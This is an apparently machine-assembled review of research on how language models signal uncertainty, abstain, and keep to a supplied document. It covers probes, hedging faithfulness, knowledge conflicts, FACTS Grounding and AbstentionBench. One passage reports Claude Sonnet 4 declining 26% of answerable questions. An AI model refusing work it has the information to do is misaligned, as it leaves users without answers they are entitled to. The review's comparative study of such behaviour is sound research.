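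For factual questions, ranking is the weaker of the two. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that got 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce errors to 5% by abstaining, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. Even at 0.85 the loss was about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above, which no method they found had reached on such questions. They therefore recommend that the model give its uncertain answers with a warning. A strict rule against errors would remove every answer that is 60% likely to be right, while a label lets the user keep those answers as leads.

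### Signs of uncertainty inside the model

Instructing a model to label its confidence does little good unless the model has some internal signal of its uncertainty, the instruction can get the model to express that signal in its text, and readers act on the labels.

The simplest evidence that models have an internal sign of their own ignorance is that their answers tend to vary when they lack the knowledge. Yona and colleagues build on this by proposing that "I am uncertain" should mean that the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. They call labels used this way faithful. To label an answer faithfully, a model needs information about how consistently it gives that answer, but not about whether the answer is true.

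In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 unsolvable mathematics problems to five open-source reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Many were ordinary competition problems with a necessary fact deleted. The prompt told the models to use only the information provided and, if that was not enough, to respond "I don't know" and give a reason. In the main comparison, the weakest model did so on 17% of the unsolvable problems and the best on 54%. In one failure, the model made up a $9.99 handling charge and used it to calculate an answer.

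The researchers then interrupted the reasoning partway through, for instance wherever the model had written "wait", and asked for an immediate answer. Among cases where a model had repeated itself until it ran out of space, it could correctly answer "I don't know" at one of these stops more than half the time. Models that went on to invent an answer could correctly say "I don't know" less often. At each stop the researchers also asked the model to explain why the problem was unanswerable. Many of the explanations were correct, but the question was leading because its wording revealed that something was wrong with the problem.

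In their other test, the researchers recorded the long list of numbers that a model uses to represent each word or piece of a word, instead of asking the model. They did this while the models worked on 2,000 problems, each in a solvable and an unsolvable version. They then trained a very simple program called a linear probe to use these numbers to tell the two versions apart. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. On new problems, it became more accurate as the model's reasoning went on, and by the end it was right more than 80% of the time for most models, compared with 50% for guessing.

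A probe can find information that the model itself never uses, so the researchers' practical use of the sign is more convincing. They monitored it during the reasoning and nudged the model towards abstaining when the sign was strong. This raised correct abstentions from 17% to 61% for the weakest model and from 54% to 78% for the best, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by one or two percentage points.

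Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why the sign so often fails to affect the answer. They used ten small models and three sets of questions, some with no definite answer and others with the necessary passage missing. Just before a model writes its first word, it has a score for every word it could write. The researchers took the highest score among words that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure":

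margin = best score for answering − best score for abstaining

A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and a negative one predicts that it will abstain. These predictions matched what the models wrote in 97.6% of cases. The margin was generally lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.81. But for 27% of the unanswerable questions it was still positive, so it was not low enough to predict an abstention.

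A language model consists of many small parts arranged in layers, and each part adds a little to a running total. The margin is therefore a sum of the parts' contributions. To find which parts matter, the researchers gave each one a kind of dimmer switch and had a training program adjust the switches to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They also added a general pressure to turn every switch off in one run and on in another. A part that stayed on despite the pressure favours answering, one that stayed off despite it favours abstaining, and one that followed the pressure both times is irrelevant. Only about 5% of the parts in a typical model mattered by this test.

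The parts that favour answering tend to sit in earlier layers. Most of those that favour abstaining come later, after the total has already moved a long way towards an answer, and are often too weak to reverse it. Strengthening the abstaining parts up to threefold reduced the share of unanswerable questions the model answered from about 30% to 20%, but raised wrongful abstentions on answerable ones from 32% to about 42%. A small separate program that read each part's contribution made the right decision 12 percentage points more often than the model did, and wrongful abstentions fell to about 13%.

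Both experiments support the claim that models carry such a sign, but they concern questions that can't be answered from the information given. A forgotten birthday is a different problem because the question has an answer that the model fails to recall. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions from their findings. On such errors, Yona and colleagues cite studies in which models were internally confident but wrong, and in which probes trained to detect truth worked poorly on new kinds of questions. The sign seems to track how unsettled an answer is, and no instruction can make it reveal an error that the model has learned as a fact.

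### Getting the sign into percentages

The mathematics experiment suggests that telling a model to admit ignorance may not be enough, since its prompt asked for "I don't know" and the models mostly answered anyway. Asking for a percentage has worked better, at least in large models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. The questions covered spatial puzzles, calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

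Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random among four options and always giving 25% as the confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. Nearly all of its labels were either close to 25% or above 80%, and it was badly overconfident about puzzles and book quotations.

A model can get a good Brier score partly by answering well, so it helps to compare its score with what it would have got from a flat label, meaning the same confidence on every answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right. Had it marked every answer "82.7%", it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Its actual score was 0.103, and lower is better, so its varying labels carried information about which answers were right. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored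 0.105 with only 70.5% right, where a flat label would have scored 0.208. Varying the labels therefore improved the volunteer's score much more than Gemini's.

A model's stated confidence can also be more informative after it has solved a problem than before. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the two. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC was 0.50 before, no better than chance, and 0.79 after. The gain was modest for factual recall, perhaps because recall involves little working to look back on. For both kinds of task, a prompt should ask for the answer first and the confidence label second.

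Even well-calibrated percentages can be less informative than the model's behaviour. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers. The calibration errors were almost the same, at 0.036 and 0.043, but agreement had more than twice the "resolution", a measure of how much accuracy differs between high- and low-confidence answers. The flat labels in the example above have a resolution of zero. The comparison isn't exact, because the pooled calibration figures come from partly different questions for each signal, but it suggests that repeating a question is more informative than asking the model how sure it is.

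### Getting the sign into words

Most users never ask for a percentage and get ordinary sentences, with or without a "probably". In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested whether such wording matches a model's real uncertainty. For each question, they collected one answer to judge and 20 more for comparison. They measured the model's internal confidence as the share of the 20 that agreed with the first answer. Another language model rated how decisive the first answer sounded, from 0 to 1.

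faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

When asked who produced the Indian film *Yuva*, GPT-4o-Mini answered "A.R. Rahman" without hedging (decisiveness 1.0), although its internal confidence was only 0.40, which gives a faithfulness of 0.40. When asked who wrote the screenplay of *Partner*, it answered "Uncertain, but maybe Kumaar", with a decisiveness of 0.25 and an internal confidence of 0.10, which gives a faithfulness of 0.85. Both answers were wrong, but only the second was hedged. The measure can also give an honest admission of uncertainty a low score. When the model repeatedly answered that the author of *The New Troy* was uncertain, its consistency was counted as full confidence, so the answer scored badly.

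The overall score averages faithfulness over all levels of internal confidence, weighting each level equally. A model that never hedges gets 0.5. With no instruction about uncertainty, the 16 models scored between 0.36 and 0.54. The researchers also tried simple instructions, one of which told the model to "convey this uncertainty linguistically by precisely hedging this answer". With the best of four wordings for each set of questions, the models scored between 0.50 and 0.62. No wording was best in every case. Twelve more elaborate strategies, such as promising a reward or giving the model a shy personality, added at most 0.08 to a model's average.

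MetaFaith, their own method, has a language model write the instruction. The most successful version told the model that it had "high metacognitive sensitivity and precise awareness of your internal uncertainty", metacognition being the ability to monitor one's own thinking. It also supplied a list of phrases with numbers, such as "almost certain" for 0.92, "likely" for 0.71 and "about even" for 0.51. Across all the question sets, this raised average scores by up to 0.30 over no instruction and up to 0.24 over the simple one. The results on PopQA show which part of the prompt did the work:

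| Model | No instruction | Simple instruction | With phrase list | With phrase list and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

In every model, the phrase list alone accounts for at least half of the gain over the simple instruction. For Qwen and Llama, the simple instruction was slightly worse than no instruction.

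A model that attached "about even" to everything would score as high as the best result in the table. Its decisiveness would always be about 0.5, which is off by 0.25 on average, so it would score 0.75. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model hedged the right answers, since it may just have hedged more.

A year later, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) gave reason to doubt that hedging phrases reliably reflect a model's confidence, even if a model is allowed to use "perhaps" differently from people as long as it does so consistently. For 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Liu and Cohan calculated the average internal confidence behind each phrase, again from repeated answers. The phrases differed very little. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the typical spread between phrases was 8% of their average, so if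 the average were 0.80, most phrases would lie within about 0.06 of it. Meanings also shifted between tasks. The confidence behind a GPT-5 phrase on one set of questions predicted its confidence on similar questions with an average error of 0.11, but the error was 0.26 on other sets.

Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order from task to task, but much of that agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the agreement in ranking fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (1 means the same order every time, and 0 means no relation). So readers can learn something from whether a model hedges, but little more from whether it writes "possibly" or "probably". A tag with two settings may therefore lose less information than one would expect, although the experiment covered hedging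 phrases, not tags.

They also tried a MetaFaith prompt on four of the models. The spread between phrases shrank in all four, from 29% to 13% in Llama 3.1 8B. This would happen if the prompt made the models hedge more freely without choosing their hedges any better.

The method also doesn't seem to make models that reason at length more faithful. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, found that MetaFaith's prompt left faithfulness about unchanged, though it improved accuracy. They examined the written reasoning and not the final answers, so the result may not hold for users who read only the answer. Their comparison of two versions of Qwen2.5 7B suggests that doubt expressed in the reasoning can mislead users who do read it. After training on long chains of reasoning, the model questioned itself far more in writing,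 and its decisiveness on graduate-level science questions fell from 0.96 to 0.58. Its internal confidence changed much less, staying above 0.9 on one measure and falling from 0.91 to 0.82 on another.

Overall, the evidence favours stating confidence in numbers rather than words. In the I-CALM experiment, too, GPT-5 mini's stated percentages separated its right answers from its forced guesses fairly well. A user who wants words can have the model pick a percentage first, then convert it to words using a fixed list.

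### What readers do with labels

Readers take different hedging phrases to convey quite different levels of confidence. In the human ratings behind MetaFaith's phrase list, people on average put "almost certain" at 92%, "likely" at 71% and "unlikely" at 21%. A reader will therefore see a large difference between answers that use different phrases, even though the model's internal confidence in them may be nearly the same.

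Some evidence suggests that people like faithful labels. Liu, Yona and colleagues showed three graduate students 120 pairs of response sets, with one set in each pair produced using the simple instruction and the other using MetaFaith. The students judged which set communicated the model's confidence in a more helpful, reliable and informative way, and they chose MetaFaith 83% of the time. But all three worked with language models, and the test measured preference, not whether the labels led anyone to reject a wrong answer. On that question, the researchers cite earlier studies in which expressions of uncertainty made people more cautious and helped people and AI systems working together to get more tasks right. This caution helps only if the model hedges the answers that are more likely to be wrong, which is difficult for models to do.

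Too many labels can also wear readers out. Yona and colleagues discuss the objection that users prefer decisive answers and may take constant hedging for incompetence. They suggest labelling only the particular date or line of code that is in doubt. That seems sensible, but it is untested, and it makes the unlabelled text look safer by contrast.

Kalai and colleagues had models answer each SimpleQA question twice, and the results can be used to estimate how often unlabelled text would be wrong. Suppose that a label instruction worked perfectly, so that the model flagged every answer that would change on a second attempt and no others. The unflagged answers would be those that stayed the same both times, and about 13% of these were wrong for Gemini 3 Pro, 25% for GPT-5, 29% for Grok 4 and 37% for Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were unusually obscure, so the rates should be lower in everyday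 use.

Someone who checks only the flagged statements will pass all of these errors on. Labels are a reasonable guide to what to check first, but a missing label doesn't justify skipping the check when a mistake would be serious. A developer testing a label instruction should therefore count the errors in both labelled and unlabelled answers.

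## Using only the supplied document

Abstention and confidence labels both depend on how well a model can judge its own memory, and models do this only moderately well. A document-only instruction is meant to avoid this problem by limiting the model to the supplied document. The lamp summary is then based on the report about the 48 nurses, which the user can open and check, rather than on what the model learned about lamps in training.

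### What the instruction can ask for

The instruction to use only the supplied document is best read as a limit on what the answer may assert. Every factual claim has to follow from the document, with no outside help except word meanings, logic, arithmetic and undisputed common knowledge. Where the document contradicts the model's memory, the answer follows the document. No model can follow the instruction literally, because a model without any memory could not read the document. The lamp report, for example, doesn't explain what a nurse is or how many days a week has.

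Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, set nearly the same limit. One of their prompts, for a model that checks answers against a document, rules out world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". In the prompt's example, the document states only that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits, so the claim "Bananas are cheaper than apples" counts as unsupported even if it is true.

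Here is the same line applied to some statements about the lamp trial:

| Statement | What it needs besides the report | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| The trial lasted 42 days. | A week has seven days | Yes |
| Nurses with the bright lamp slept about half an hour longer. | Rounding | Yes |
| Each of them gained nearly 22 hours of sleep on average over the trial. | The 31 minutes is a daily figure and covers days off | Only if the report states this |
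| The bright lamp made them sleep longer. | The two groups were otherwise alike | Only if the report supports this, for example by describing random assignment |
| Bright light shifts the body clock. | Knowledge of physiology | No, even though it is true |

The third and fourth statements are the difficult ones, because they look like plain deductions. The arithmetic in the third is correct (31 × 42 = 1,302 minutes), but it relies on an assumption the report may not state. In the fourth, nurses who chose the bright lamp themselves might have slept better even without it.

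Google Cloud recommends asking for "calculations and logical deductions based strictly on the provided text", which would allow the first two statements and exclude the last. Its stricter sample prompt also forbids the model to use "your own knowledge or common sense", which, if read literally, would exclude even the 42 days.

### Passages that contradict the model's memory

A correct answer may have come from the document or from the model's memory, which makes it hard to tell whether the model obeyed the instruction. Researchers therefore create what *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) calls a knowledge conflict, in which a passage in the prompt contradicts a fact the model memorised. An answer that matches the passage almost certainly came from it.

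Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, built such conflicts separately for each model they tested, later including GPT-5.2. They started from existing sets of questions with at least two acceptable answers, each with its own passage. One question is about the most common occupation in a place called Kodimunai. One passage describes the many residents who fish for a living, and another describes the many who work in IT, medicine, education and trading.

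To find out which answer a model believed, the researchers asked it separately whether each one was correct, yes or no. Models tend to agree with whatever a yes/no question suggests, so the researchers used several wordings. They counted an answer as a belief only if the model accepted it every time and rejected the alternative.

The researchers then prepared three passages for each question. The first agreed with the model's belief. The second, taken from the original collection, contradicted it plausibly. The third was a passage that GPT-4o had rewritten to contradict the belief implausibly. In the researchers' example, a model believes that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The plausible contradiction gives the pull of Mars as the cause, and the implausible one gives a dance party.

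In the document-only task, the prompt described the model as a system that "strictly answers questions based only on the given context" and told it not to use external knowledge. The model had to choose one of four answers, and the right answer was the one the passage supported, which for the dance-party passage was the dance party.

The same passages also served for other tasks. In one, the model only had to copy out the sentence that answered the question. In another, the prompt reversed the instruction and told the model to ignore the passage and answer from its own belief. The table shows the scores, in per cent, with agreeing, plausible and implausible passages, in that order:

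| Model | Document only | Copying a sentence | Memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65 / 29 / 38 | 77 / 77 / 85 | 63 / 18 / 51 |
| OLMo2-7B | 57 / 49 / 55 | 54 / 66 / 74 | 56 / 12 / 31 |
| OLMo2-13B | 26 / 16 / 5 | 67 / 67 / 73 | 58 / 32 / 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79 / 47 / 43 | 75 / 71 / 80 | 83 / 49 / 63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87 / 70 / 42 | 78 / 80 / 81 | 77 / 26 / 48 |

Every model did worse on the document-only task when the passage contradicted its belief. Even the much larger GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. Sun and colleagues call this the largest gap, but their detailed results show larger ones for Qwen2.5-7B (36 points) and Qwen2.5-14B (46 points). Still, a 31-point gap in a leading commercial model is enough to show that size and better training had not solved the problem.

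Conflict between a passage and a model's prior knowledge had little effect on copying, and some models copied better from implausible passages. The researchers suggest that these passages are less ambiguous because they are so unlike ordinary knowledge. A model can apparently find and reproduce a sentence that contradicts its prior knowledge, but is less reliable when it has to use the content.

The memory-only column shows that the passage also interferes with answers from memory. When told to ignore the passage, GPT-5.2 got 89% right if the passage matched its memory, 34% if the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 72% if the passage was implausible. The models therefore mix the two sources rather than simply favoring memory, and an instruction to use only one of them reduces the mixing without ending it.

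The gaps probably overstate how often memory overrides a document. When the passage agrees with what the model remembers, a model that misreads it can still answer correctly from memory, so memory raises that score and lowers the other two. Passages about invented subjects would have given a neutral baseline, because the model has no memory of them. Few users would complain if a model rejected a passage's claim that a dance party made the grooves on a moon, so the scores with plausible passages are closer to what happens when someone attaches a real report.

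### Stronger wording and repetition

When a model ignores an instruction, wording it more forcefully, as Amazon Web Services does with capital letters, may help or hurt. Sun and colleagues tested three strengths of wording on two small models: "Try to answer based on", "Answer the question based only on" and "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Averaged over all tasks, Mistral-7B's score rose slightly, from 46% to 49%, while OLMo2-7B's fell from 45% to 31%.

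The average does not show the results for the document-only task. With plausible contradictions, Mistral scored 58% under the weak and neutral wordings and 54% under the strong one. This result is hard to interpret because Mistral scored lower with agreeing passages than with contradicting ones in this experiment, the opposite of the main finding. Sun and colleagues nevertheless write that the overall pattern held. Current models may respond differently to capital letters than these two did, but the experiment gives no reason to expect capital letters to help much.

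*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested whether telling models to treat contradictory data as authoritative made their text more faithful to it. Nine open-weight models wrote text in four languages from small sets of structured facts, some of them deliberately false. The instruction did not make the text more faithful, but there was little to improve, since false facts lowered the faithfulness score by only about 1% of the scale without the instruction.

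Rewording the question may work better than changing the tone. *Two Views, Two Strengths* cites an earlier finding that models are more faithful to a passage when given opinion-based prompts, which present the passage as someone's statement and ask what that person thinks. For the lamp report, the equivalent would be to ask "How much longer did the nurses sleep, according to the report?" instead of "Does bright light help nurses sleep?" The first question is about the document, so the answer depends less on what the model learned about light in training.

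Sun and colleagues also changed the passages themselves. In one version, GPT-4o added an explanation of why the contradicting answer was right. In the Kodimunai passage, the explanation was that better education and easier access to nearby cities had led to the jobs in IT and medicine. In another version, the researchers repeated the plain passage until it was about as long as the one with the explanation.

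Explaining a claim or repeating it mostly made the models follow the passage more closely. With explanations, Qwen2.5-14B's document-only score on plausible contradictions rose from 70% to 86% and Mistral's from 29% to 42%, though OLMo2-7B's fell slightly. Repetition worked about as well as explanation, or better, which is surprising because repeating a claim adds no evidence for it.

The same changes can do harm when a task depends on the model's memory. Explanations cut Qwen2.5-14B's memory-only score on plausible contradictions from 26% to 4%. The paper is less consistent about repetition, which its abstract lists among the strategies that harm memory tasks but its detailed discussion finds less harmful than explanation. When the model was supposed to report two conflicting answers, repetition reduced errors overall, but the remaining errors tended towards the answer that appeared more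 often in the prompt. If a search step returns five copies of a press release and one independent study, the model may therefore give the press release more weight than it deserves.

For a user who only wants the model to keep to one short report, pasting it in twice is cheap to try.

### Evidence that models usually follow the document

Models appear far more obedient in a later experiment. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) took 450 questions from PopQA and put one false sentence before each. For example, one sentence named David Nutter as the director of an obscure film by Gus Trikonis, and the model then had to say who directed the film.

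With no instruction about sources in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99% of the time, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 98%, DeepSeek V3 96% and Llama 4 Maverick 85%. For 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata then added "Based ONLY on the following document, answer the question" and told the models not to use prior knowledge. All five models followed the false sentence every time. A caption elsewhere in the paper gives 91% or more for every subgroup, perhaps because that count includes answers that matched neither name.

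The instruction therefore worked, but it could add only about 15 percentage points for Llama and one to four for the others. The reverse instruction, to use the model's own knowledge because the document might contain errors, had a much larger effect. It cut the share of false answers to between 6% and 12% for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but only to 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek.

Models are less likely to follow a source when they have already answered the question. In another version of the test, the model first answered from memory and then read "New source disagrees", followed by the false sentence. Claude switched to the false answer 85% of the time instead of 99%, and DeepSeek 53% instead of 96%. Gemini's rate hardly changed. For the best-known third of the subjects, Claude switched only 72% of the time. These prompts didn't tell the model to use only the document, and that instruction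 might have raised the rates again. Still, someone who has already asked a chatbot about lamps and sleep would do better to attach the report in a new conversation.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) also found that models tend not to use what they already know when they are given a document. Its researchers picked questions that a Qwen and a Llama model could answer correctly without any document. They then supplied faulty material and a prompt that permitted the models to use their own knowledge. When the material contained a wrong fact, Qwen got only 8% of these questions right and Llama 12%. Qwen mostly copied the wrong fact, while Llama mostly declined to answer. The researchers concluded that permission was not enough, and had the models write down what they knew before seeing the material.

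An instruction to use only the supplied document will often reinforce a model's existing tendency to rely on that document. This is convenient if the document is right, but if it is wrong, the instruction removes the small chance that the model would have contradicted it.

### Why the experiments disagree

GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points when passages contradicted it, while GPT-5.5 adopted a contradicting sentence nearly every time. The tests involved different tasks, so the results don't necessarily conflict, even though both models come from the same company.

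Jeripity Venkata's document is a single sentence containing the answer, so the model only has to copy a name. *Task Matters* found that conflict barely affected copying. Its document-only questions, however, required the model to read a passage, work out what followed from it and choose among four options, one of which could be the model's own belief. This gives memory more chances to interfere. The small effect of false data on the nine open-weight models is consistent with this explanation, because those models only had to put given facts into sentences.

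The selection of questions also matters. Sun and colleagues kept only questions on which a model held a consistent belief. Jeripity Venkata kept all 450, although the models could answer only 40% to 62% of them correctly without help. In many cases, then, the models probably had no firm memory to overcome. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence about 99% of the time even for the best-known subjects.

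Plausibility probably plays a part too. GPT-5.2's 31-point gap is for passages that GPT-4o had deliberately made implausible. Jeripity Venkata drew the false names at random from answers of the same kind, so few were absurd. In one sentence, the father of the American politician Rand Paul was an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE. Llama did not follow 60 of the false sentences, and a minority of those were impossible in this way.

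Two early experiments gave different results on how often models follow a passage that contradicts their memorised answer. In one, researchers replaced a name in a passage but left the rest unchanged, and models kept their memorised answer about 47% of the time. In the other, researchers used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed these about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata explains the difference by noting that a swapped name leaves other details that still point to the original, which makes the passage slightly inconsistent.

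The models also differ in age, and GPT-5.5 may be better at this than GPT-5.2. Neither experiment ran both models on the same questions. But test design explains enough of the difference to suggest a practical distinction. A current model asked how many nurses took part in the lamp trial will almost certainly give the report's number. It is more likely to bring in outside beliefs when asked what the trial implies for hospital lighting, and more likely still if the report's answer is surprising.

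### Long answers from real documents

FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) launched with Google Research in December 2024, tests longer answers based on a supplied document, such as summaries, explanations and rewrites. It has 1,719 examples, about half of them private so that developers can't tune their models to them. The documents cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. They average about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest have up to 32,000.

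People wrote a system instruction and a request for each example. A typical instruction limits the answer to the context, then adds "Do not rely on external knowledge or sources". In one example, the document describes a robot that cleans skyscraper windows, and the user asks how such robots work and what they mean for window cleaners. Jacovi and colleagues excluded requests that needed mathematics, complex reasoning or expert knowledge, so the test covers the easier requests that users make.

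Other language models judge the response. They first check whether it meets the request, because a model could otherwise avoid errors by being vague. For example, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" agrees with a financial report but is useless to someone who asked for the reasons. The judges then check whether the document supports every claim that needs support, and the response fails if any of those claims is unsupported.

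For version 2, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the examples but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They also made the test one of four in a larger suite. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the suite is managed by Kaggle, Google's own platform for data science competitions. The table gives some of the grounding scores from December 2025, beside the same models' scores on the suite's closed-book questions:

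| Model | Grounding | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

These models are now about a year old, and their successors may do better, although newer models did not always score higher at the time. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5. Knowing more did not guarantee that a model would keep to the document either. Gemini 3 Pro answered more than twice as many closed-book questions as Gemini 2.5 Flash but had about the same grounding score, and o3 recalled facts fairly well but was poor at leaving them out of its answers.

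A score of 70% sounds worse than the near-perfect obedience in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, but the units differ. Suppose that a response makes 20 claims and each has a 98% chance of being supported. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole response passes is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

A model could keep to the document in nearly every sentence and still fail a third of the time. The failure rate matters more to a user, since one invented side effect can spoil an otherwise faithful lamp summary. Many failures may also involve no conflict between the document and the model's memory. The model can follow everything in the document and then add a helpful detail from memory, which a test with one-name answers would never detect.

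The judges often disagree with human raters. Cheng and colleagues compared the two on 320 responses, and the counts here are calculated from their published rates. The humans failed 68 responses, of which Gemini 2.5 Flash also failed 33 and GPT-5 failed 46. The humans passed the other 252, of which Gemini failed 42 and GPT-5 failed 69. On average, the judges passed about 70% of the responses, while the humans passed 79%. The scores in the table may therefore be several points too low, and small differences between models mean little.

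A model that judges whether a response keeps to a document must also set aside its own knowledge, and it can fail to do so. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, one of the judges in version 1 of FACTS Grounding, grade an answer based on a passage that recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache. The question was whether one can treat a toothache at home, and the expected answer was yes. The response said yes and repeated the passage's advice, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was harmful, even though the grading prompt included an explicit instruction not to check facts.

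FACTS Grounding also doesn't test whether a document-only instruction is worth adding. Every prompt in the test contains one, so the scores measure how well models comply, not what the instruction changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro might have scored 74% without it, or 40%. Measuring the instruction's effect would require running the same requests again without it.

*MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading passages, compared an ordinary prompt with a "context-faithful" one, using 959 questions and six models. When a second passage was added to questions that a model had answered correctly from one passage under both prompts, accuracy fell to 98.9% with the ordinary prompt and 94.8% with the context-faithful one. The researchers caution that the context-faithful prompt changed how the models used the passages, how much they relied on outside knowledge and how often they abstained, so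 they can't attribute the loss to any single clause.

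## When the document does not contain the answer

Suppose someone attaches the lamp report, tells the model to use nothing else, and asks what side effects the nurses had. The report doesn't mention side effects, and the only right response is to tell the user that. A better memory would let the model supply a forgotten birthday, but no amount of knowledge would justify a definite answer here, because the user limited the model to the report.

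A question can lack a definite answer for other reasons too. If the report gives prices for more than one lamp, "What did the lamp cost?" is ambiguous. If the text gives the difference in sleep as 31 minutes and a table gives it as 13, the report contradicts itself. And if the trial ran for its full six weeks, "Why did the hospital stop the trial early?" has a false premise. The model should ask which lamp the user means, give both figures, or correct the mistake. Researchers usually count all three responses as abstention, because none of them gives the definite answer the user asked for.

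### What models put in the gap

Because trial reports usually cover side effects and dropouts, a model summarising the lamp trial might invent the sentence "Two nurses in the bright-lamp group reported mild headaches, and none left the trial." The fabrication is hard to spot because a reader would expect every part of it. Headaches are a plausible side effect of a bright lamp, and two is a believable number in a group of about 24.

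"No serious side effects were reported" is more awkward. It could pass a check against the document, because it is literally true of a report that never mentions side effects. But most readers would conclude that someone had asked the nurses about side effects.

Models seem most likely to make up a missing answer when general knowledge can supply one. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) tested how models use retrieved passages in Japanese and English, including passages that lacked some of the necessary information. Most models abstained appropriately, but they often made up an answer when the question was ambiguous and general knowledge offered one. Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on every task with contradictory evidence, while many other models relied on a single source. But it also declined 26% of the main questions despite having enough information to answer them, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for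 Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A model can even attribute invented text to the document. In one published example, a small model called OLMo 7B read that a college counsellor was advising Betty and James, and was asked which of them wanted to study science or technology. It chose Betty and supported this with a sentence about her interest in computer science, which it falsely presented as part of the text.

The opposite error is to treat missing evidence as a "no", which OpenAI's prompting advice warns against. *DeclineCraft* (2026) gave models questions whose answers were on pages newer than the ones they could use. Without a search step, the models denied the question's premise in 32.4% of responses instead of admitting that they lacked the information. This fell to 13.8% with one search and 17.5% with repeated searches, so retrieving documents made the error less common even though the models couldn't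 find the answer in them.

### Six kinds of unanswerable question

The example of Betty and James comes from a much broader test by researchers at Meta. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and ran them on 20 models. They sorted the questions into six kinds. The table gives an example of each, with the share on which one of the smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B, abstained:

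| Kind of question | Example | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| No known answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | 53% |
| Out of date | What is the current audience score of a television series? | 95% |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative inventor alive? | 73% |
| Missing context | What happens at the university every February? (The passage lists events in other months.) | 69% |
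| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss the college basketball tournament? | 82% |

The lamp question is an example of missing context. The February question came with an instruction to use only the passage, and Qwen2.5 32B correctly replied that the passage mentioned no February event. The researchers made other questions with missing context by deleting everything before the last sentence of a mathematics or science problem.

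A response counted as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, asked for clarification, corrected a premise or added sufficient caveats. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human raters 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was close to 100% for most models on most datasets.

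Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average recall, at 71%, and GPT-4o reached 69%. Model size made almost no difference. The smallest version of Llama 3.1 scored 66%, and the largest, which is about fifty times bigger, scored 68%. Recall varied widely between datasets. It was nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer, and close to zero on medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient.

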